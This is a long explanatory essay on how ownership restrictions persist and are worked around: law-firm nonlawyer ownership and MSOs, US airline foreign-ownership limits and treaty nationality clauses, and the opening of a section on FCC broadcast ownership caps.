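When the case returned to the Second Circuit, the firm had narrowed it to one argument. It claimed that the ban infringed its First Amendment rights to associate with clients and to go to court, because outside money would let it charge less and take more clients. The judges assumed that outside money would lower the firm's prices but still rejected the claim. In their view, the right to go to court belongs to the client, not to a business paid to represent the client, and a rule that makes legal services slightly more expensive does not infringe it. New York therefore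 had to show only that the ban was rationally connected to a legitimate aim, and keeping third parties out of the lawyer-client relationship was enough.

Under that standard, the judges did not have to decide whether the ban works or whether a milder rule would work as well. Courts applying European Union law must consider the second question, because a member state may restrict who owns a service company only if no less restrictive measure would achieve the same result. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, applied this test to Germany's ban in *Halmer Rechtsanwaltsgesellschaft UG v Rechtsanwaltskammer München* (2024).

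In March 2021 Daniel Halmer, a lawyer, transferred 51 of the 100 shares in his firm to SIVE, an Austrian company that was not a law firm. The firm had rewritten its articles of association to keep SIVE from using its majority. Under the new articles, only lawyers could manage the firm, and shareholders could not instruct or threaten them. Removing a manager without a serious reason required a unanimous vote, and shareholders had limited access to clients' information. The Munich bar association revoked the firm's registration anyway.

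The Bavarian court that heard Halmer's case doubted that Germany needed the ban, because German law already prohibited shareholders from interfering with a lawyer's work. It also noted that a 2022 reform had let members of many other professions, including architects, artists and boat pilots, become part-owners if they worked in the firm. The court added that a lawyer who owned shares but did very little work could care about money as much as any investor.

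The EU's Court of Justice upheld a ban on outside investors owning law firms. It reasoned that an investor disappointed with the return might press the firm to cut costs or look for a certain type of client, and might withdraw the money if the firm refused. That threat alone gives the investor indirect influence, and the court held that a member state may conclude that articles of association and conduct rules would not prevent such influence. The court accepted that the ban deprives law firms of capital that could help them grow. Its ruling allows EU countries to keep such bans but does not require them to.

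The court's argument about influence also applies to parties that own no shares. A lender, or a supplier the firm could not easily replace, can make the same threat.

Other countries have accepted the risk of outside ownership. Investors have been able to buy equity in law firms in various countries for nearly 20 years, according to *Private Equity Investment in U.S. Law Firms* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Sidley that cites the Legal Services Act 2007 in England and Wales and similar reforms in Australia. Lawyers in those countries still practise, so outside ownership is at least compatible with a working legal profession, but this doesn't show whether clients pay less or get worse advice.

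### Arizona and Utah open the door

Arizona's supreme court abolished Rule 5.4 in 2021, hoping that investment and new kinds of firm would make legal help cheaper for people facing problems such as divorce, debt or eviction. A law firm with nonlawyer owners, which Arizona calls an alternative business structure (ABS), needs a licence from the court and must meet audit and other requirements.

Outside investors entered the market quickly. *Legal Innovation After Reform*, a Stanford study, reports that the number of these firms rose from 19 in 2022 to 136 (Engstrom, Knowlton and Ricca 2025). By April 2026 Arizona had approved more than 150 (The Washington Times 2026). Among firms licensed in 2024 whose ownership is known, 59 percent were owned entirely by nonlawyers. The investors include several finance companies and a reality television star, and the accounting firm KPMG launched a law firm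 in 2025.

Much of the money went into personal injury law, which was not what the court intended. Many firms also looked for business outside Arizona. They cannot open branches in states that keep Rule 5.4, but Sidley describes four other ways to get work there. A firm can refer cases to lawyers elsewhere for a share of their fees, or ask a court in another state to let its lawyers appear in a particular case. It can also rely on rules that allow out-of-state lawyers to work temporarily, or supply temporary lawyers through a staffing company. The Arizona Republic reported in February 2026 that many of the licensed companies "operate more like call centers than law firms".

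The court has since tightened the programme. The Arizona Supreme Court's *Amending Arizona Code of Judicial Administration Section § 7-209* (2026) requires that a licence benefit people in Arizona at least in part, and that the firm's lawyers provide some legal services themselves. The State Bar of Arizona had asked the court to go further and put the burden on applicants to show how their licence would help, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arizona Bar Wants Tighter Restrictions on Investor-Fueled Firms* (2026). In July the court refused a licence that its own committee had recommended by a divided vote. The Arizona Supreme Court's *Alternative Business Structure Application of DMX Partners, LLC* (2026) cites too little connection to Arizona and no clear plan to improve access to legal services there.

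Utah chose a narrower reform in 2020, a supervised trial called a "regulatory sandbox". For approved companies, it waives the ownership ban, the rule that only lawyers may practise law, or both. Utah's supreme court later excluded companies that wanted only the ownership waiver, and participation fell from 39 companies in 2022 to 11 in April 2025. Many that left planned to move to Arizona.

A few other places allow limited outside ownership. Since 1991 Washington, D.C. has let nonlawyers own part of a firm if the firm provides only legal services and the nonlawyer owners follow the lawyers' rules of conduct. In 2025 Puerto Rico adopted a rule that lets nonlawyers own up to 49 percent of a firm, and it will review the rule after three years. Washington State's bar association has approved a pilot programme on nonlawyer ownership.

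More populous states have moved the other way. Since January 2026 California has prohibited its lawyers from sharing fees with nonlawyer-owned firms from other states unless they meet specific criteria. Florida, Maryland and Texas have also restricted their lawyers' dealings with such firms. By April 2026 bills against these firms were advancing in Illinois and Colorado. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce and the Colorado Trial Lawyers Association both supported the Colorado bill, although their members often face each other in court.

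### Independence and protectionism

The Institute for Legal Reform's *Selling Out* (2023) defends the ban on outside ownership as a way to protect client confidentiality and lawyers' loyalty to their clients. The argument may be right, but the institute also has another reason to want investor-funded firms to have less money, because it is part of the US Chamber of Commerce, whose members are often the defendants when those firms sue.

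Critics say the ban protects lawyers. Stanford Law School's *Regulatory Innovation at the Crossroads* (2025) describes a crisis of access to legal help, worsened by outdated rules that "prop up a lawyers' monopoly". The law professors Edward Adams and John Matheson argue that nonlawyer-owned firms and other nonlawyer services could reduce or even eliminate the shortage of affordable help, and would make law firms compete harder, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Adams & Matheson on Nonlawyer Ownership of Law Firms* (2026).

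Arizona's experience should provide a test of both arguments, but the results are hard to interpret. The Arizona Republic found that 10 percent of licensees had been accused of mishandling cases, misleading clients or defrauding consumers, and reported that regulators had done little about the accusations. Engstrom and colleagues found minimal consumer harm, and official disciplinary proceedings against only two firms. These findings are compatible, because an accusation may be false, and a regulator that rarely acts will bring few proceedings however badly firms behave. Showing that outside ownership was to blame would also require the rate of similar accusations against lawyer-owned firms doing the same kind of work.

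The evidence that Arizona's reform improved access is also weak. Engstrom and colleagues report that technology and new pricing models in the two states have helped firms reach individuals and small businesses. But personal injury lawyers generally take payment only if the client wins, so an injured person with a good claim could already find a lawyer before the reform. Advertising for more of these clients does little for someone facing eviction. Counts of licences and complaints don't measure what clients paid. Eric Elliott, who runs a marketing company for law firms, told The Washington Times that the data are so limited that "both sides can selectively cite" them.

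Arizona may also have attracted an unusual group of investors. It was the only state that had fully lifted the ban, so it drew companies that wanted a base for national business. If every state had lifted its ban at the same time, fewer of these companies would have needed to register in Arizona, and the remaining firms might have been closer to what the court wanted.

Protectionism cannot fully explain why the ban survived. Lawyers brought the New York lawsuit and wrote the failed ABA proposals, and the judges who ended Arizona's ban were lawyers too. But the critics' argument doesn't require every lawyer to be self-interested, only that the people who decide whether to admit new competitors mostly come from the profession that would face them.

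### How a management services organization works

Investors who want to put money into law firms in other states mostly use a management services organization (MSO), an investor-owned company that runs a firm's business side for a fee. Doctors, dentists and vets have used the structure for decades, according to National Law Review's *Law Firm MSOs, Capital and AB 2305*.

Three partners own a law firm that earns $20 million a year in legal fees. They pay their other lawyers $4 million and spend $10 million on everything else, including advertising, software, offices and support staff. That leaves the partners $6 million.

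The partners set up a management services organization (MSO) and transfer to it the employees and assets that the firm does not need for legal work. The firm keeps its lawyers, its clients, their files and the accounts that hold clients' money. An investor pays the partners $12 million for 60 percent of the MSO. The partners keep the other 40 percent and still own the whole law firm.

The firm then signs a long-term contract to buy from the MSO the services it used to provide for itself. Providing them costs the MSO $10 million a year, and it charges the firm $12 million. The investor receives $1.2 million of the $2 million profit, and the partners receive $800,000. The firm has $4 million left after paying its lawyers and the MSO, so the partners' total income is $4.8 million a year. In effect, they have sold a fifth of their future income for $12 million.

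The arrangement is lawful only if the $12 million pays for services and is not a share of legal fees. Greenberg Traurig's *Anatomy of a Law Firm MSO Transaction* explains that the fee should reflect the fair market value of the services. The firm might pay a flat sum, the MSO's costs plus a margin, or an amount for each lawyer or office. Some states expressly restrict fees set as a percentage.

If the contract instead gave the MSO 60 percent of the firm's legal fees, the MSO would still receive $12 million in an ordinary year, and the accounts would look the same. But if the firm won a large case, the two contracts would pay the MSO different amounts.

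| How the firm pays the MSO | Firm's legal fees | Fee to the MSO | Investor's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee, ordinary year | $20 million | $12 million | $1.2 million |
| Flat fee, good year | $30 million | $12 million | $1.2 million |
| 60 percent of legal fees, ordinary year | $20 million | $12 million | $1.2 million |
| 60 percent of legal fees, good year | $30 million | $18 million | $4.8 million |
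| Excessive flat fee, ordinary year | $20 million | $16 million | $3.6 million |

Under the percentage fee, the investor's profit quadruples when clients' cases bring in 50% more. This gives the investor a stake in how the lawyers run those cases, which clause (a) is meant to prevent.

The last row shows why a flat fee is not enough. At $16 million, the MSO would take everything left after the lawyers' pay, even though the contract states no percentage. A flat fee that the parties reset every January to match the previous year's results would also follow the firm's profits, with a one-year delay. A regulator would have to compare the fee with the market price of the services and check again whenever the fee changed.

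### The Dudley DeBosier deal and control through services

Dudley DeBosier, a personal injury firm in Louisiana, made such a deal in January 2026. It moved its technology, finance and other back-office assets into a new company, Orion Legal, and sold a stake in that company to the private equity firm Uplift Investors, as Bloomberg Law's *Wake Up Call* (2026) reported. The law firm pays Orion fees for these services. Its founding partners still own all of the law firm, and the law firm also invested in Orion, according to PrivSource's *Uplift Investors Forms Orion Legal MSO with Dudley DeBosier Injury Lawyers* (2026).

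Baird's *Uplift Has Formed Orion Legal with Dudley DeBosier* notes that the parties did not disclose the terms. Outsiders therefore can't compare Orion's fee with the market price of its services to tell whether Orion is a supplier or a hidden part-owner.

Hughes & Coleman, a Kentucky law firm, joined Orion in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Firm is MSO Orion’s Second Partner* (2026). By July Orion had also added Bottaro Injury Lawyers, which practises in Rhode Island and Massachusetts, according to Orion's lawyers at Holland & Knight (2026). Uplift can own the company that runs marketing, technology and finance for several local law firms, even though it can't own a national one.

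Other investors have made larger deals. Rafi Law Group, based in Phoenix, raised $125 million in March for an MSO reportedly worth about $450 million, according to Sheppard's *Capital Meets Counsel* (2026). Most early deals involved personal injury firms, but the large corporate firm McDermott Will & Schulte has also considered one.

An MSO's services can give it some control over legal work. In a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Breydo describes what happened in healthcare, where investors have owned MSOs for three decades. Many arrangements started with independent boards of doctors. The MSOs then took over staffing, scheduling, patient intake and software for raising revenue. Each step looked like ordinary business management, but over time the MSOs gained practical control of professional decisions. Regulators later challenged some of these structures, and several states passed laws to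 limit them.

Law firms could follow the same path. An MSO that runs a firm's advertising influences who calls the firm, and its intake software may influence which callers the firm accepts as clients. The MSO's executives talk to the managing partner every day about how many callers become clients and how fast cases close. None of this is an instruction about a particular case, so a breach of the rule against directing a lawyer's judgment would be hard to prove.

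The Court of Justice's reasoning in *Halmer* applies more strongly to a firm that relies on an MSO than to Halmer's own firm, because an MSO could threaten to withdraw support staff, software and advertising, while SIVE could have threatened to withdraw its money. Breydo proposes giving the firm a real right to end the contract if its independence suffers, along with independent directors and an ethics committee at the MSO. The right to leave is probably the most important of these, but it helps only if the firm could quickly find another supplier or rebuild its own back office.

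### How much of the ban is left

Regulators have mostly accepted management services organizations (MSOs) and tried to limit them. A 2025 Texas ethics opinion allowed lawyers and investors to co-own them, but warned against paying the MSO a share of legal fees or letting it influence lawyers' judgment. California's October 2025 law requires a flat fee that does not rise with the amount a client recovers, and prohibits payment for referrals. Between August and November 2026, Illinois and California enacted further rules for law firms' MSOs, Sheppard reports. Regulators can enforce the new requirements through professional discipline, and private parties can sue over them.

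These laws may do more to protect MSOs than to stop them. Investors who had worried that a court might declare the whole structure illegal now have conditions they can follow. If they can earn a satisfactory return through an MSO, they also have less reason to campaign for repeal of Rule 5.4.

The ban still limits investors' returns and control. Sidley notes that outside investors in accounting firms can take part of their return from the revenue-earning business, while a law firm's MSO can earn only its fee. Investors in the MSO get no share of the gains from a large verdict and no formal say over cases. *The Next Roll-Up Target* (Gelsi, 2026) estimates the market for legal work at $400 billion, and the publicly disclosed deals cover a tiny part of it.

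For about four decades, Rule 5.4 kept outside investors out of nearly all American law firms, and they still cannot own one outside Arizona and a few smaller programmes. But they can now profit from a firm's growth without owning it, and a price of $125 million for part of one management services organisation (MSO) suggests that this substitute is valuable. If MSOs spread through the profession as they did in medicine, and regulators do not check what they charge and decide, investors will have bypassed the ban without another state repealing it.

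## How national law and air treaties together kept foreign ownership of airlines capped

Foreigners may own part of an American airline, but they may not control it. Since 1938 US law has limited them to 25 percent of an airline's votes, and two administrations have tried and failed to raise that limit. Most other countries have similar limits. The treaties that govern international flights also usually let a country refuse an airline whose owners are not from the airline's home country. If a government drops its own limit, its airlines may therefore lose their foreign routes.

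### The US citizenship test

To get a certificate from the Department of Transportation, an airline must pass the citizenship test that Virgin America at first failed. The president and at least two-thirds of the board and other managing officers must be US citizens, and US citizens must hold at least 75 percent of the votes and have actual control of the airline. A corporation must also be organised under US law, and a partnership qualifies only if every partner is a US citizen.

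The statute does not limit foreign loans or foreign purchases of non-voting shares. The department's guidance partly fills that gap. According to *U.S. Airlines* (2019), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, the department may let foreigners hold up to 49 percent of an airline's total equity (voting and non-voting shares together). It has generally done so only when the investors came from countries with an "open skies" agreement, which removes most limits on routes and fares, or when their holdings were clearly passive and scattered.

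The department reviews each airline about every five years, and whenever its ownership changes substantially. But GAO's *Airline Competition* (1992) found that investors could complete a purchase before the review ended. If the department then found a violation, it preferred to negotiate changes rather than ground the airline. By October 1990, for example, Japanese investors held all the voting stock of Hutchinson, a small cargo airline. The department didn't rule against the airline until August 1991, when it gave Hutchinson 90 days to restructure. The investors sold their shares to US citizens before the deadline.

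Congress first set citizenship requirements in the Air Commerce Act of 1926, with a threshold of 51 percent. GAO's *Issues Relating to Foreign Investment and Control of U.S. Airlines* (2003) describes this as a condition for registering an aircraft, while Alexandrakis's *Foreign Investment in U.S. Airlines* (1994) describes it as a rule about an airline's voting stock. Both may describe the same rule, since an airline needs registered aircraft. The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 raised the threshold to 75 percent. Alexandrakis attributes the 1926 rule to military planners, who wanted a reserve of pilots and aircraft, and the 1938 increase to New Deal economic protectionism.

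Industry analysts told GAO that the restrictions originally had four purposes: to keep subsidies for a new industry out of foreign hands, to fit the system of air treaties, to keep foreign aircraft out of US airspace, and to give the military access to civilian planes. By 1992 the first and third mostly no longer applied, because federal subsidies were a tiny fraction of airline revenue and foreign airlines already flew to many cities in the American interior. The military reason was still strong. Under the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, airlines volunteer aircraft and crews for emergencies in return for peacetime military business. During the Gulf War, participating airlines carried 63 percent of the passengers and 25 percent of the cargo flown to the region.

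### An investor with few votes and half the equity

Suppose a new airline raises $100 million by selling $40 million of voting shares and $60 million of non-voting shares. A foreign airline buys some of each, and US citizens buy the rest.

| | Voting shares | Non-voting shares | Share of votes | Share of total equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US citizens | $32 million | $20 million | 80 percent | 52 percent |
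| Foreign airline | $8 million | $40 million | 20 percent | 48 percent |

The foreign airline is within the 25 percent limit on votes and just under the 49 percent guideline on equity. But because it has put up nearly half the money, it has a strong reason to want more than a fifth of the influence. The department uses the actual-control test to decide whether the airline has more than that. Past rulings show what the department looks for.

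The department would check whether the non-voting shares let their holder block decisions. In a 1983 case, a foreign investor owned all the non-voting stock of Page Avjet, which let him stop a merger or liquidation. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed airlines at the time, accepted the company as a citizen only after Page Avjet gave the voting shareholders the right to buy him out if he blocked a decision.

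The Department of Transportation would also read any loan agreement. In 1980 the Civil Aeronautics Board rejected Silvas Air Lines because a foreigner with 25 percent of the votes had also lent the airline money and could veto each payment from the loan. However, the department has said it does not expect to treat debt as foreign control unless the borrower defaults or the lender has special rights, according to a Congressional Research Service report.

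An airline's American shareholders may not be independent of its foreign owner. Willye Peter Daetwyler, a Swiss citizen, founded an air freight company and kept 25 percent of its votes and a third of its board seats, the most the law allowed a foreigner. The other shareholders, directors and officers were Americans, but they worked for companies he owned. The Civil Aeronautics Board refused the application in 1971, saying that a company arranged to barely meet the legal requirements must prove that it also complies with the law's purpose.

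In 1989 the Dutch airline KLM supplied about $400 million, or 57 percent of the equity, for a buyout of Northwest Airlines, but took only about 5 percent of the votes. The US Department of Transportation still found that Northwest's new parent was not a US citizen, because KLM had a large stake to protect, could exert influence without votes, and competed with Northwest on some routes.

Northwest agreed to put KLM's equity above 25 percent into a voting trust and to cancel KLM's right to appoint a financial advisory committee. KLM's board representative would take no part in decisions about competition or international aviation. In January 1991, after heavy losses across the industry, the Department of Transportation relaxed its interpretation of the law to let foreigners hold up to 49 percent of an airline's equity. It then let KLM keep up to that share of Northwest's equity outside the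 trust.

The department's limit on equity was its own interpretation, so it did not need to ask Congress before nearly doubling the equity it had first allowed KLM. It could not change the 25 percent limit on votes, which is in the statute.

### The nationality clause

An airline needs another country's permission to fly there. Governments exchange these permissions in air services agreements, most of which are between two countries. An agreement sets out the routes and lets each government name airlines to fly them. A typical nationality clause lets the other government refuse a named airline if it is not satisfied that nationals of the airline's home country have "substantial ownership and effective control".

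Alexandrakis traces the clause's first appearance in a treaty to the 1946 Bermuda agreement between the United States and Britain. The World Economic Forum's *A New Regulatory Model for Foreign Investment in Airlines* (2016) counts more than 4,000 air services agreements in force. The paper cites an estimate by the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, that about 90 percent of those negotiated since the Second World War contain some version of the clause.

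Suppose a country abolishes its own ownership limit, and a foreign company buys its main airline. If the airline flies to 50 countries under agreements with the usual ownership clause, each of those countries may now refuse it. The buyer would need assurances from most of them to know what it was buying. The World Economic Forum compares the arrangement to a lock with two bolts, national law on the inside and treaties on the outside. It adds that airlines have little reason to lobby against the national limit, since taking more foreign money could endanger their international routes.

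Governments also use the nationality clause to protect what they have bargained for. The World Economic Forum imagines that the United States gives South Korean airlines unlimited access but keeps tight limits on Chinese ones. Without the clause, Chinese investors could buy a Korean airline and fly passengers from China to the United States through Korea. China would then have less reason to open its own market to American airlines. Unions fear that airlines would move to countries with cheaper labour and weaker rules, as many shipping companies have done.

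Australia's law shows how much the treaties matter. It sets no limit on foreign ownership of airlines that fly only within Australia, but caps it at 49 percent for those that fly abroad. In 2016 Virgin Australia's domestic airline was 80 percent foreign-owned. The government was evidently willing to accept foreign owners where treaties did not apply.

But the Australian example also shows that treaties can't fully explain the American limit. Congress could have made the same exception for airlines that fly only within the United States, a far larger market than Australia's, but it has not. Virgin America wanted to start as that kind of airline.

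The nationality clause allows governments to refuse an airline but does not require them to. The United States has waived the clause when doing so did not help an airline from a country with a more restrictive agreement. For example, it accepted Aerolíneas Argentinas when Spanish investors owned and controlled the airline. *Airline Ownership and Control Rules*, by the aviation research firm CAPA, reports that Lufthansa enlisted the Austrian and Swiss governments to get waivers from other countries when it bought their national airlines. A determined buyer can therefore get around the clause, but only one country at a time, and a later government may withdraw its country's waiver.

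### One limit for the European Union

The European Union changed the national laws first. In the 1990s it created a single aviation market and replaced each member state's nationality requirement with a common one. An airline with an EU licence must be more than 50 percent owned, and effectively controlled, by EU countries or their citizens. It no longer matters which EU country the owners come from, so Italy cannot object if French investors own all of an Italian airline.

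The EU's internal reform did not bind countries outside the EU, which could still refuse an airline because of its owners' nationality. An Italian airline with French owners might lose its right to fly from Rome to another continent, because Italy's agreement with the destination country still required Italian owners.

In 2002 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that several member states' separate agreements with the United States contained discriminatory provisions, including the nationality clauses, that broke EU law. The member states then gave the European Commission a mandate to negotiate with Washington for all of them. Agreements with other countries also needed changes, so the EU set out to rewrite each one to allow a "Union carrier", an airline owned and controlled by nationals of any member state. Many of these agreements still had the old wording in 2016.

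European airlines merged before that work was finished, and structured their companies to protect their routes. Air France and KLM combined under one holding company, and British Airways and Iberia under another. Each airline kept its own brand, board and ties to its home country. CAPA calls the claim that voting control stayed in the home country a kind of "legal fiction" that works because no government has challenged it. Japan, for example, accepted KLM after Air France acquired it.

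The EU also tried to get the American limit raised. A 2007 agreement let any EU airline fly to the United States from any point in the EU, and both sides agreed to a later stage that would set their foreign ownership limits at 49 percent. The United States did not go ahead with that stage. CAPA attributes this to strong pressure from American unions, and notes that the EU was already at 49 percent and had nothing left to offer in exchange.

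### Attempts to raise the American limit

US airlines were short of money in 1991, and several large ones had gone bankrupt or closed. In June, five months after relaxing the equity guideline, the Secretary of Transportation proposed letting foreigners hold 49 percent of an airline's votes. Airline employees' representatives feared that a foreign airline with a stake in an American one would discourage it from competing on international routes, and that American crews would lose their jobs as a result. The Defense Department worried that foreign investors would press airlines to leave the reserve fleet. Members of both houses introduced bills to relax the restrictions, and in 1993 a national commission on the airline industry recommended allowing 49 percent for investors from countries that offered equivalent terms, but Congress did not raise the limit.

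In May 2003, the Bush administration again proposed raising the foreign ownership limit to 49 percent, through an amendment to a bill renewing the powers of the Federal Aviation Administration. The amendment kept the requirement for American control. Most major airlines supported more access to foreign capital, and some wanted to abolish the restrictions. The unions' transport federation opposed any relaxation, citing national security and the welfare of American workers. The Association of Flight Attendants preferred case-by-case review of foreign investments. Congress left the limit at 25 percent and used the same bill to write the actual-control test into the statute.

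The department next tried, in November 2005, to reinterpret "actual control" so that foreigners could take part in commercial decisions. Supporters argued that the department could interpret the phrase because Congress had left it undefined. Opponents replied that when Congress adopted the phrase, it also adopted the department's past rulings on it.

The proposal kept decisions about commitments to the reserve fleet in American hands. But Continental, and even Delta, which supported the change, pointed out that a foreign investor with power over purchasing could sell the long-range aircraft the military needed, leaving the airline with nothing useful to volunteer. The department replied that foreign owners would have the same commercial reasons as American ones to keep such aircraft, and promised to investigate if investors' decisions weakened an airline's ability to take part.

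Members of Congress introduced bills to delay the change for a year. In 2006 the House and Senate each added the same clause to their versions of a spending bill, barring the department from using the money to complete or carry out its proposal. This was easier than passing a new definition of control, since Congress has to pass spending bills anyway. The department withdrew the proposal before Congress had to enforce the clause.

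A 2018 House bill, which never got out of committee, would have raised the limit on foreign voting interests to 49 percent and cut the required share of American directors from two-thirds to 51 percent.

### Alliances and joint ventures

Foreign airlines were more interested in getting American passengers than in owning American airlines. A British airline may fly from London to New York, but it may not carry passengers on to Buffalo, because US law reserves domestic flights for US airlines. By 1992 American, Delta and United had 60 percent of the domestic market and were using it to fill their flights across the Atlantic. A European airline without an American partner had no comparable supply of passengers.

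KLM first tried to secure those passengers by investing in Northwest. In 1993 the two airlines formed the first international code-sharing alliance with antitrust immunity. Code-sharing lets an airline sell seats on its partner's flights under its own name, and antitrust immunity lets partners coordinate fares and schedules in ways that could otherwise violate competition law. In 1997 KLM decided to sell its Northwest shares and concentrate on the alliance, which evidently gave it enough of what it had wanted from ownership.

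British Airways had more difficulty investing in USAir. In 1992 it offered $750 million for 44 percent of the equity, 21 percent of the votes, and significant influence over major investment and financing decisions. It withdrew the offer before the department ruled, partly because of the changes the two governments were discussing to their air agreement. It later invested $300 million without that influence. The alliance never worked as the airlines had hoped, and it ended in 1997.

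Airlines have since used joint ventures to share revenue as well as passengers. Under antitrust immunity, the partners plan a group of routes together and divide the revenue, so each cares less about which one carries a passenger. CAPA reported in 2017 that such ventures controlled 80 percent of North Atlantic capacity. It quoted Rigas Doganis, a professor who studies airlines, as saying that the ventures "make a mockery of ownership rules".

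Delta owns 49 percent of Virgin Atlantic and half of the two airlines' joint venture. If the venture earns $100, Delta receives $50 directly and has an interest in 49 percent of Virgin Atlantic's $50, for a total of $74.50. US routes accounted for 72 percent of Virgin Atlantic's seats in May 2017. CAPA concludes that Delta effectively controls the venture, and says many observers think it controls Virgin Atlantic as a result. Delta's share of the earnings doesn't establish whether it can also overrule Virgin Atlantic. That depends on their contracts and on how badly Virgin Atlantic needs the venture.

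These substitutes have limits. Partners must pay for separate management, cannot fully combine their businesses, and can leave. The US government must also grant the immunity, and often requires the partner's home country to sign an open skies agreement first. A foreign airline in an alliance gets access to American passengers but cannot dismiss its partner's chief executive or sell the partner's aircraft.

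An alliance also does little for a foreign company that wants to start its own American airline. Virgin Atlantic was interested in a cheap domestic service that would feed its transatlantic flights, according to the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank that wants Congress to repeal the restrictions. Virgin America got its certificate in 2007, about five months after the department's initial refusal, but only once Virgin Group had given up most of its formal powers, far more than airlines usually give up to join an alliance.

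### How strong the pressure was

By 2019 hardly anyone seemed to be pressing for a higher limit. GAO asked 20 organisations, including airlines, unions and investment banks, what would happen if foreigners could hold 49 percent of the votes while Americans kept control. Several expected little change. American airlines were profitable enough to buy back their own shares. Foreign airlines already had alliances with the major carriers, and new airlines struggled to get gates and landing slots however much money they had.

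Officials said that foreign ownership of US airlines was generally no more than 15 percent, below the 25 percent the law allowed. The one exception they named was Polar Air Cargo, in which the German-owned delivery company DHL held 49 percent of the equity and 25 percent of the votes, the maximum allowed for each.

These answers are weaker evidence than they seem. GAO chose its interviewees and did not claim that they were representative. Four foreign airlines and a private equity firm, the kind of investors the limit was supposed to be holding back, declined or did not respond. GAO also asked its question on the assumption that Americans would keep control, and two industry associations said that foreigners might be more interested if they could have control. Investors may therefore have had little use for a higher limit because the actual-control test would have made the extra votes less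 valuable.

Demand for foreign capital was much stronger when airlines were losing money. In 1992 officials of two major airlines and a start-up told GAO that they could not raise money in the United States, but that foreigners were offering more than the law let them accept. In 2003 GAO again found keen interest in new sources of capital. The limit on foreigners' votes survived both periods, so it has faced real but intermittent pressure.

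The World Economic Forum, which wants to replace ownership tests with one based on which country regulates an airline, says that the restrictions persist "largely through inertia". It also cites concerns about safety, labour standards and treaty bargaining, and notes that many major airlines have become more interested in protecting their own markets. Inertia is a reasonable explanation for why thousands of old treaties remain unchanged, but not for what happened in Washington, where unions organised against each major proposal and Congress moved to block the Department of Transportation in 2006.

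The security argument has weakened since the early attempts. Defense Department officials told GAO in 2019 that 49 percent foreign ownership would probably be manageable if it did not bring control, and that airlines were offering more aircraft than the reserve fleet needed. But they said the department has no right to seize aircraft that airlines have promised, so an owner who opposed a war might try to withdraw them. This concern supports keeping the control test more than it supports keeping the 25 percent limit.

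The American limit on foreign voting stakes in airlines has not changed since 1938, although the equity guideline is looser than it was in 1989. Foreign airlines have not found a way to control an American partner, but they have found a good substitute for owning one, which probably reduced the pressure for repeal.

### Changes under way in 2026

The American limit was still 25 percent in April 2026, according to Việt Nam News' *Balance critical as Việt Nam considers higher foreign ownership in aviation*. Recent activity in Congress has been towards tighter rules. In *House Bill Targets Foreign-Adversary Ownership Of GA Companies*, Ryan (2026) describes a bill that would expand federal review of foreign adversaries' purchases in general aviation, which covers private and business flying rather than airlines.

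Some countries with less capital have moved towards a 49 percent cap on foreign ownership. Canada raised its limit from 25 to 49 percent in 2018, but allows no single foreigner more than 25 percent and still requires Canadian control. Vietnam's construction ministry has proposed an increase from 34 to 49 percent and says Vietnamese shareholders would keep control. Critics worry about sovereignty and security, and in Vietnam a shareholder with more than 35 percent can veto some strategic decisions.

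Minority stakes remain common elsewhere too. In October, Brazil's competition authority approved a $100 million investment that gives American Airlines 8 percent of the Brazilian airline Azul, subject to conditions on governance (Comoglio, 2026, *CADE Approves American Airlines $100M Stake in Azul*).

EasyJet is a larger test of the European limit. It has its headquarters in Britain, which has left the EU, but it needs EU licences for its bases and routes in the EU. TTG Italia's *Azionisti easyJet* explains that EU investors should therefore own a majority of its shares. In November 2026 they held 35.07 percent. EasyJet complied by suspending the votes on 233.9 million shares held by non-EU investors, according to UA.News' *easyJet shareholders back £5.7bn Apollo takeover*. Based on the share count implied by the takeover price, this left EU investors with about half of the remaining votes.

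At the same meeting, shareholders approved a £5.7 billion takeover by Apollo, an American private equity firm. Apollo's funds will hold no more than 49.9 percent of the new parent company, just under the European limit. The founder's family, which owned about 15.3 percent of easyJet, chose shares in the new parent instead of cash. Whether the deal satisfies the rest of the European test depends on who appoints the managers and what Apollo can veto. EU officials are preparing to review the ownership rules to stop foreign investors from gaining effective control of airlines, according to The Irish Times' *EasyJet shareholders approve £5.7 billion Apollo takeover* (2026). EasyJet hopes to complete the sale by the end of March 2027.

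## How a cap on foreign ownership of broadcasters survived by being waivable

The percentages that limit foreign ownership of American broadcasters have not changed since Congress wrote them into section 310 of the Communications Act of 1934. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, can let foreigners exceed one of them, but it rarely did so for broadcasters until 2013. In September 2026 it cleared foreign investors, including the sovereign wealth funds of three Gulf governments, to hold nearly half the equity in the company that owns CBS.

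### What section 310 forbids

Foreign governments, foreign citizens and companies organised under foreign law may not hold a broadcast licence. An American company may hold one unless foreigners own or vote more than one-fifth of its stock, according to the U.S. Code's *License ownership restrictions*. If another American company controls the licence holder, a separate threshold of one-fourth for foreign ownership or voting applies to that parent.

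The FCC cannot waive the 20 percent limit for a broadcaster. The 25 percent limit is weaker, because the FCC may refuse or revoke a licence for exceeding it only "if the Commission finds that the public interest will be served by the refusal". The FCC calls 25 percent a "benchmark".

Read literally, that wording requires the FCC to justify a refusal. In practice, the burden is on the company, which must petition the FCC before foreign ownership of its parent exceeds 25 percent and explain why the extra foreign money would serve the public.

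A commercial broadcaster can usually avoid the stricter 20 percent limit by putting its licences in a subsidiary and letting foreigners invest in the parent. Paramount's 28 television stations, for example, belong to wholly owned subsidiaries. The limit has probably lasted partly because a large company loses little by obeying it. A non-profit station with no parent company has fewer options. The FCC counts each seat on its board as an equal share of the votes unless its bylaws provide otherwise, so one foreign member on a four-member board would hold 25 percent of the votes and put the station over the limit.

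Congress was worried about war, and according to the Los Angeles Times' *FCC approves foreign owners for a merged Paramount-Warner Bros* (2026), its members wanted to keep hostile foreigners from using American airwaves for propaganda. They also feared espionage, since a foreign-owned transmitter could signal to enemy ships. The original rule, in the older text in DINF's *License ownership restrictions* (1997), also disqualified a licence holder that had any foreign officer or director. Congress removed that ban in 1996.

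### Counting votes through a chain of companies

Foreigners often own part of a company that owns part of the broadcaster's parent, so the FCC has to work out how much of the parent they hold. It calculates equity and votes separately, and either can put the parent over the 25 percent cap.

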